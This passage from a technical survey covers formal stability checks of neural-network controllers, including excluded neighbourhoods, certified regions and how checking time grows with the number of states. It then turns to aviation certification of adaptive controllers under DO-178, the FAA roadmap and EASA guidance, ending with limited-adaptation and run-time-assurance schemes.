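Splitting boxes does not help right next to the equilibrium, where the pendulum learner's grid test also failed. In the last example, the bounds for any box that touches zero allow V to be 0 now and positive at the next step, so they cannot rule out a rise in V. Linear formulas solve this problem in that simple loop, but in nonlinear loops the fall in V shrinks to zero at the equilibrium and eventually becomes smaller than the error in the bounds. Most checkers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. For their pendulum, Chang and colleagues left out a ball of radius 0.2, which includes angles of up to about 11 degrees.

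A loop can pass a check that leaves out a neighbourhood of the equilibrium without being asymptotically stable. Under x(t+1) = 1.03x(t) − x(t)³, V = x² decreases from every state with |x| between 0.2 and 1, but zero is unstable and the state settles near 0.17 or −0.17. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* warns that the unchecked region can lead to false results and a controller that fails to stabilize the plant. Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who also leave out a neighbourhood, state that their check does not establish asymptotic stability.

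Li and colleagues exclude a small level set of V from their check, instead of a ball or box. The check proves that every trajectory starting in the larger certified set enters this small set in finite time and stays there, which may be enough in practice. Hu and colleagues go further by using dReal outside a small ball and analyzing the linearized loop separately inside it. If the two regions meet, the two results together prove asymptotic stability.

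Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, guarantee local stability through the controller's structure. The controller combines a stabilizing linear controller with a learned correction that becomes negligible near the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is locally exponentially stable for any weights. A condition on the states further away still needs checking after training.

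### Staying inside the checked region

Trajectories can leave a box even if V decreases everywhere inside it, so the usual solution, as with the pendulum learner, is to certify only a level set of V that fits inside the box. In discrete time, the state can jump past the boundary in one step, so Ledesma Martin and Pauli add a margin around the box wide enough to contain every possible next state. The level they certify must be below the lowest value of V in that margin.

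Yang and colleagues use a less restrictive condition. At every state in the box where V is below some number ρ, V must fall and the next state must also be in the box. These states form the certified region. Suppose a system has two state variables that each shrink by 10 per cent per step, V is the sum of their squares, and the box is the square from −1 to 1. The older approach certifies only the largest circle that fits inside the square, which has an area of about 3.14, while the new condition certifies the whole square, which has an area of 4.

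The new condition also does not require V to fall at states outside the certified region. This was essential for a six-state quadrotor (a four-rotor drone, here simplified to motion in a vertical plane), because under the older condition a search always found counterexamples during training.

### How the work grows with the number of states

A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points for two states, a trillion for six and 10²⁴ for twelve. At a billion points per second, checking six states would take 17 minutes, eight would take 116 days and twelve would take about 32 million years. Branch and bound is much faster on many problems because it uses large boxes wherever V falls by a wide margin, but its worst-case running time also grows exponentially with the number of states.

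Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, calculated the worst-case number of boxes for a system with n states. If the checker uses only a limit on how fast a function changes, this number can grow as (1/δ)ⁿ, where δ is the required precision. If it also uses the slope at the centre of each box and a limit on the curvature, the exponent falls to n/2. For six states, making δ four times smaller then multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 64 instead of 4,096. Wei and colleagues designed their networks so that these limits are easy to calculate.

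The table shows checking times for trained controllers. An observer's estimation errors count as variables because V depends on them as well.

| Source | Plant | Variables | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 33 s |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Yang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor with lidar and an observer | 8 | 8.9 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 4 s |
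| Li and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | 21 hours |
| Li and colleagues | Planar quadrotor (proof only that the state stays in a set) | 6 | 58 hours |
| Wei and colleagues | Pendulum | 2 | 1 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Pole on a cart | 4 | 14 s |
| Wei and colleagues | Planar quadrotor | 6 | 8.5 minutes |
| Wei and colleagues | Robot arm | 8 | 9.5 hours |

These times cannot be used to rank the methods, because the networks, conditions and regions all differ. The region that Li and colleagues certified for the pole on a cart was about 330 times as large, by volume in state space, as the best earlier one. For the pendulum, the region of Wei and colleagues covers 72 per cent of a box that contains every angle and speeds of up to 3 radians per second, compared with 29 per cent for the method of Chang and colleagues. Comparisons on identical problems are more informative. For the Van der Pol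 oscillator, a standard two-state test system, dReal took almost 11 hours to do what the extended α,β-CROWN of Li and colleagues did in 4 seconds.

Full checks of a plant as a whole appear to have reached at most eight variables so far. In the robot arm example, all eight describe the plant, while in the lidar example four describe the quadrotor and four describe the errors in the observer's estimates. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) attributes the extra difficulty of controllers that cannot measure the whole state to these added error variables.

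Beyond that size, researchers rely on searches and samples. Li and colleagues trained a controller for a twelve-state quadrotor and simulated more than a million trajectories, all of which converged. Yet longer searches often found states that violated the Lyapunov condition, so V did not prove stability, although the controller may well be stable. For the six-state quadrotor, their search found no violations in a region about 150,000 times as large as the best earlier one, but the formal check covered only a smaller level set and did not prove convergence to the equilibrium.

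Larger networks also take longer to check. With the method of Wei and colleagues, the main part of the check for the pole on a cart took 13 seconds when V had two layers and 78 seconds when it had four. For the arm, making V half as steep reduced the time from 9.5 to 5.1 hours. They warn, however, that making V much flatter speeds up the check mainly by lowering its relative precision.

### Plants with unknown dynamics

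A checker needs equations, so the engineer of an unknown plant must first learn a model and then allow for its errors. Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, train one network to predict the plant's rate of change and another to serve as V. They require V to fall under the learned model at a rate of more than

β = M·(K_f·d + α + K_φ·d)

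Here M is a limit on the slope of V, and K_f and K_φ limit how fast the true and learned dynamics can vary. The greatest distance from any state and input to the nearest data point is d, and the largest error at the data points is α. If M is 3, K_f and K_φ are both 2, d is 0.01 and α is 0.005, then β is 0.135. If V falls at this rate under the model, it also falls on the real plant.

The margin forces the check to leave out a larger neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because V cannot fall that fast there. With V = x²/2 and a model that gives dx/dt = −x, V falls at the rate x², which exceeds 0.135 only when x is more than about 0.37 from zero. The margin also requires a lot of data. For two states and one input, each between −1 and 1, a regular grid needs about five million points to keep d at 0.01. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the engineer knows K_f and the linearized plant. All three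 of their examples have two states.

Hu and colleagues need far less data because they assume more about the plant. The engineer supplies a list of functions, such as sin x and u, and the plant's dynamics must be a weighted sum of them. With exact measurements, the method can recover the weights once there are at least as many samples as functions and the samples are varied enough. With noisy measurements, it requires V to decrease under every model consistent with the data. Their examples include a levitated ball with three states. If the list omits a function that matters, the proof does not apply to the real plant.

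### Checking again after every update

A full check is far too slow to run after every update of a controller like DeePO, the policy gradient method that ran on a bicycle, which can change its gain after every measurement. This is true even for a pendulum. The fastest check in the table takes about a second, and the race car mentioned earlier receives 60 commands in that time. At that rate, checking the six-state quadrotor would take as long as about 30,000 commands, and checking the robot arm as long as about two million. Even in training, Yang and colleagues use quick gradient-based searches to find counterexamples, and they run the full check only when training has finished.

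The check could still run in the background while the old controller operates the plant, with the new controller taking over only after it passes. For the quadrotor, this would allow an update about every eight minutes, which is too slow to help after sudden damage but may be enough for gradual wear.

A successful check of each controller establishes only frozen stability. If all the controllers pass with the same V and level set, the loop is also stable during learning, at least outside the excluded neighbourhood. But the methods above usually retrain V together with the controller, so frequent switches can still make the state grow, as they did with the matrices P and Q.

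Some methods reuse part of an earlier check. Li and colleagues keep the boxes they have already verified when they adjust the limits of the certified region, so they don't have to repeat the whole calculation. Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge the region in rings and check only each new ring. Both methods assume the networks stay the same.

A certificate could remain valid as the weights change if it is proved with a margin. Suppose the Lyapunov function V falls by at least 0.02 per step everywhere outside the excluded neighbourhood of the equilibrium, V changes by at most 2 per unit of state, and a one-unit change in control moves the next state by at most 0.1. V then still falls under any new controller whose output differs from the verified one's by less than 0.02/(2 × 0.1) = 0.1, and the only new check needed is that the controller keeps the plant inside the region. The learner has to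 measure the difference from the verified controller, not from the latest one, because many small changes can add up. Close to the equilibrium, V falls only slightly, so the margin allows almost no change there.

A more ambitious approach verifies a whole set of weights at once, as Kretchmar did for linear plants. In the cubic example, the factor 1.5 − k + 0.5x² stays between −1 and 1 for every x in the interval if k is between 1.25 and 2.45. One check over both x and k therefore covers all these gains, and a learner could change k within that range at any speed without losing stability. Wei and colleagues describe such a check for uncertain parameters of the plant, and the same calculation would work for a controller's weights.

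The number of variables is again the difficulty, since a pendulum controller with ten adjustable weights would need a check over twelve variables. The check is simpler if the weights affect dV/dt linearly, as the last layer's weights do when the control input enters the plant's equations linearly. It then only has to cover the combinations in which each weight is at its minimum or maximum, and ten weights have 1,024 of these. This would suit a controller that learns only in its last layer, like the F-15 networks. The papers in this section apply their checkers to finished controllers, so it is not yet known how well such a method would work on a plant whose controller is still learning.

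### The verified model and the real plant

A computer proof applies only to the equations that the engineer supplies. For example, any of these checkers could easily prove that the controller u = −20x stabilizes the plant dx/dt = x + u, because V = x²/2 falls at the rate 19x² from every starting state. The proof would be correct, but these equations omit the two actuator lags from the one-gain example, which would make the real loop unstable.

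Many published checks assume an exact model. Yang and colleagues, for instance, allow for uncertainty only in the initial conditions. Wei and colleagues require V to decrease under every disturbance up to a limit, which may depend on the state. These disturbances can also include errors in the model. In their pendulum example, the disturbance includes an oscillating torque and friction. They stress that the guarantee is only as strong as the limit on the model's error, and that finding this limit is a separate problem.

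The engineer has to add any actuator lag to the model, because a lagging actuator's position depends on earlier commands, and a limit that depends only on the present state does not cover that. Each simple lag adds a state. A planar quadrotor with one lag for each of its two control inputs would have eight states instead of six, as many as the robot arm whose check took more than nine hours.

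## How aviation rules treat a controller that keeps learning

Before a controller can fly in an airliner, an aviation authority has to accept its stability proof along with much other evidence. The authority's rules assume that software stops changing before approval. Engineers have discussed for at least two decades what evidence an authority would need to approve a controller that keeps changing.

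### Approval for software that stays the same

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects developers of flight software to follow DO-178, a set of guidelines from RTCA, a private association of aviation organizations. Jacklin explains in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008) that developers may use another method, but nobody has defined one, so the industry treats the guidelines as requirements. The paper covers DO-178B, which RTCA replaced with DO-178C in 2011.

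Under DO-178, the developer writes testable requirements, plans the tests before writing any code, and traces the code back to the requirements. Jacklin and colleagues add that the software in service must behave as it did in testing. A learning controller conflicts with this because it is meant to change its behaviour in conditions the tests did not cover.

Neural networks fit the certification process badly even if they never change in service. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Tests of critical software must also exercise every part of the code, but one input to a network exercises every neuron to some degree, so full coverage proves very little.

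Jacklin and colleagues cite a reply by Santhanam, who pointed out in 2005 that adaptive software is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and starting conditions always produce the same outputs. Determinism lets engineers reproduce a failure from recorded data, but it doesn't establish how the software will behave in runs nobody has tried, which an authority needs to know.

The one-gain law dk/dt = x² is deterministic, but its final gain depends on where the state started. A later deviation of 0.1 produces a command of −0.24 if the state started at 1 and −0.42 if it started at 3. With the actuator lags and constant disturbance described earlier, the law passes a one-hour test and fails soon afterwards every time.

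Many conventional controllers also depend on the past, since they respond to accumulated error. Engineers can approve them after a limited number of tests because linear theory covers every possible history. Making a learning controller deterministic does not give engineers a similar theory for it. If the learning restarts in mid-flight, they also cannot set its starting conditions in advance.

### Jacklin's list of gaps

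Jacklin went through 25 topics in DO-178B and judged six of them harder for adaptive software, including the requirements, the verification plan and the test cases.

One missing piece was a certification plan. By 2008, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace, apart from those that used gain scheduling. Some developers argued that existing methods could satisfy every guideline. Jacklin replied that anyone could write the required documents, but DO-178B has no measure of whether they are good enough. The FAA and its designated representatives make that judgement, and they had no earlier case to compare with.

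There were also no accepted tools for showing that learning is stable and converges correctly and quickly enough. Simulation is the usual method, but testing every combination of ten parameters with five values each takes almost ten million runs. NASA's RASCLE program reduces the work by changing the parameters in the direction in which stability falls fastest. It can find an unstable case quickly, but failing to find one does not prove that none exists.

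Jacklin doubted that Lyapunov proofs would ever provide the necessary assurance, because they depend on a model of the aircraft that damage may invalidate, they don't show how fast the controller learns, and few engineers understand them well enough to judge them. The first objection is too broad, since the proof for the one-gain law holds for every value of the plant's unknown constant, although it doesn't cover actuator lag. The second applies to many adaptive laws, but a proof of exponential stability does give a rate of recovery.

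There were also no agreed metrics for adaptive controllers. Gain and phase margins, calculated for the gains at one moment, test only frozen stability. Authorities often want failure rates below one in a billion for a system with no backup, which is hard to support with statistical methods. In the formula for the pendulum learner's error bars, reducing the permitted failure probability δ from 1 per cent to one in a billion raises ln(1/δ) only from 4.6 to 20.7. Justifying the assumed norm of the model error with comparable confidence is harder.

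For redundancy, DO-178B recommends that two different programs calculate the same result, so that a disagreement reveals a fault. But two learners can disagree even when both are working. For example, if two copies of the one-gain law observe the same state but start with gains of 0 and 1, their gains will always differ by 1, even though either copy could control the plant.

### The rules in late 2026

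The first version of the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, from 2024, distinguishes "learned AI", which developers train beforehand and keep fixed in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. For learned AI, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate, though developers need new methods to show that they comply.

The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of an AI that keeps learning. A controller that updates its weights 50 times a second goes through 180,000 versions in an hour. The evidence would therefore have to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA might need new regulations that require active monitoring or repeated certification. In its roadmap, the FAA calls this work "a lower priority" and defers it until more research has been done. It expected the subject to remain in a "discovery" stage for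 more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives more detailed guidance in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. It adds some objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled examples, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later issue. Developers must provide "learning assurance", which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the trained model performs well on new data. A network that kept learning in flight could acquire new errors after the developers had collected this evidence.

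Issue 02 also limits how critical the software may be. Aviation grades software from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, whose failure would not affect safety. EASA said it would at first exclude supervised learning from levels A and B, and accept unsupervised learning only at level D. An airliner's main flight controls are normally level A, so for now even a frozen network could not be used in them.

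In June 2026, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate without a human present. Adding reinforcement learning does not by itself permit learning in flight, because a developer can train a controller this way in a simulator and then freeze it. EASA's announcement does not mention learning in service, and neither does the summary of its AI work that EASA (2026) prepared for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. The summary does call for configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use, and for ways to detect declining performance after deployment.

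EASA began formal rulemaking on AI in November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The proposal covers systems that learn from data, including by supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

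*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods developers should use to comply with EASA's concepts. Part of the gap in tools that Jacklin described in 2008 therefore remains, even for networks that no longer learn.

The industry standard has a narrower scope. Since 2019, a joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing ARP6983/ED-324, a guideline for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. It initially focuses on offline supervised learning, so training ends before the system enters service. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from August, gives June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page also lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning,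 with a target date of June 2027.

### Freezing the controller before approval

The approach closest to existing rules is to let the controller learn in a simulator or on test flights, fix its parameters and submit it for approval. The developer can collect data in service and train a new version on the ground, but the FAA requires safety assurance for each new version before it flies.

The developer then has to demonstrate frozen stability by showing that the final controller stabilizes the aircraft in every approved flight condition, from a large enough region of starting states and with enough margin for unmodelled dynamics. Gain and phase margins are meaningful again. If maintenance crews install new versions only between flights, the controller cannot alternate between two stable settings in the air, as the learner with matrices P and Q did.

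However, a frozen controller cannot learn to handle damage during the flight in which it happens, which the F-15's networks were mainly meant to do.

### Approving a range of adaptation

Jacklin suggests narrowing what the adaptive controller has to do, so that its requirements become specific enough to verify. One way is to approve a fixed range of parameter values instead of one setting. A limiter keeps the learner's parameters inside that range. The limiter is a small piece of ordinary code that the developer can test under DO-178.

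The developer then has to prove stability for every value in the range and for every permitted change between values. Suppose the plant is x(t+1) = ax(t) + u(t) with u = −kx, where a lies between 1.1 and 1.3 and the limiter keeps k between 0.4 and 2. Each step multiplies the state by a factor between −0.9 and 0.9, so without disturbances the state shrinks by at least 10 per cent per step, however the learner changes k within those limits. If a disturbance changes the state by at most d per step, the state's distance from zero eventually stays below any bound larger than 10d.

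The worst-case factor of 0.9 is the kind of metric Jacklin found missing. It applies while the gain is changing and measures how fast the loop recovers. But it holds only for the approved range of plants. If damage raised a to 1.5, a gain of 0.4 would make the state grow by 10 per cent per step. An aircraft with many states also needs one Lyapunov function that falls for every permitted setting, and such a function may exist only for a narrow range.

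Engineers assembled much of this evidence for a single multiplier on NASA's Space Launch System, but that rocket did not go through civil aircraft certification. The FAA's roadmap has no separate category for limited adaptation. A controller that adjusts itself within fixed limits still changes in operation, so it counts as learning AI.

Developers could also restrict when the controller acts. Jacklin mentions an autopilot on Cirrus aircraft with a button that levels the wings, even from 75 degrees of roll. This function is approved as part of the autopilot, which is a tool for the pilot. Jacklin suggests that an adaptive controller might likewise qualify for a less demanding safety category if the pilot has to switch it on, but it might then have to start learning during an emergency.

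### Handing over to a simple controller

A third possibility, called run-time assurance, is to let the controller learn freely while a monitor watches the aircraft. If the aircraft gets too close to the limits of safe recovery, the monitor switches control to a simple controller with fixed parameters. Jacklin and colleagues note that a non-adaptive program nearly always supervises the learner, so the monitor could be part of that program.

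To provide evidence of stability, the developer has to know the backup controller's region of attraction and show that the monitor always transfers control before the aircraft can leave it. For the plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + 0.5x(t)³ + u(t), the backup u = −x recovers from any state between −1 and 1. If a limiter keeps the learner's command between −0.3 and 0.3, the monitor can leave the learner in charge while x is within about 0.43 of zero, because even the worst command then leaves the next state inside the backup's region. If the monitor takes one step longer to react, this threshold falls to about 0.09.

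These limits keep the state bounded, whatever the learner does. But if the monitor returns control to the learner after each recovery, the state may never settle. The backup must keep control after a transfer to guarantee asymptotic stability.

On a real aircraft, the backup's region is hard to calculate, so a monitor might instead measure how close the loop is to instability. Jacklin describes a method that NASA developed for the X-38, an experimental crew return vehicle. The method adds small movements to the elevator and rudder at chosen frequencies, then uses the response to calculate the stability margins during flight. The results agreed well with a simulation. A learning controller could change its gains before the measurement was complete, so the developer would also need to limit how fast it learns.

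The FAA's roadmap lists run-time assurance as a research topic, mainly for learned AI. It raises the questions of whether the monitor's model is correct, how confident anyone can be in the backup, and why the backup should not be the main controller if it can guarantee safe performance. A developer could answer the last question by saying that the backup is safe but slow or uncomfortable, and that the learner improves on it in normal flight. That answer does not work for a learner meant to save a damaged aircraft, because the damage may leave the backup unable to fly it.
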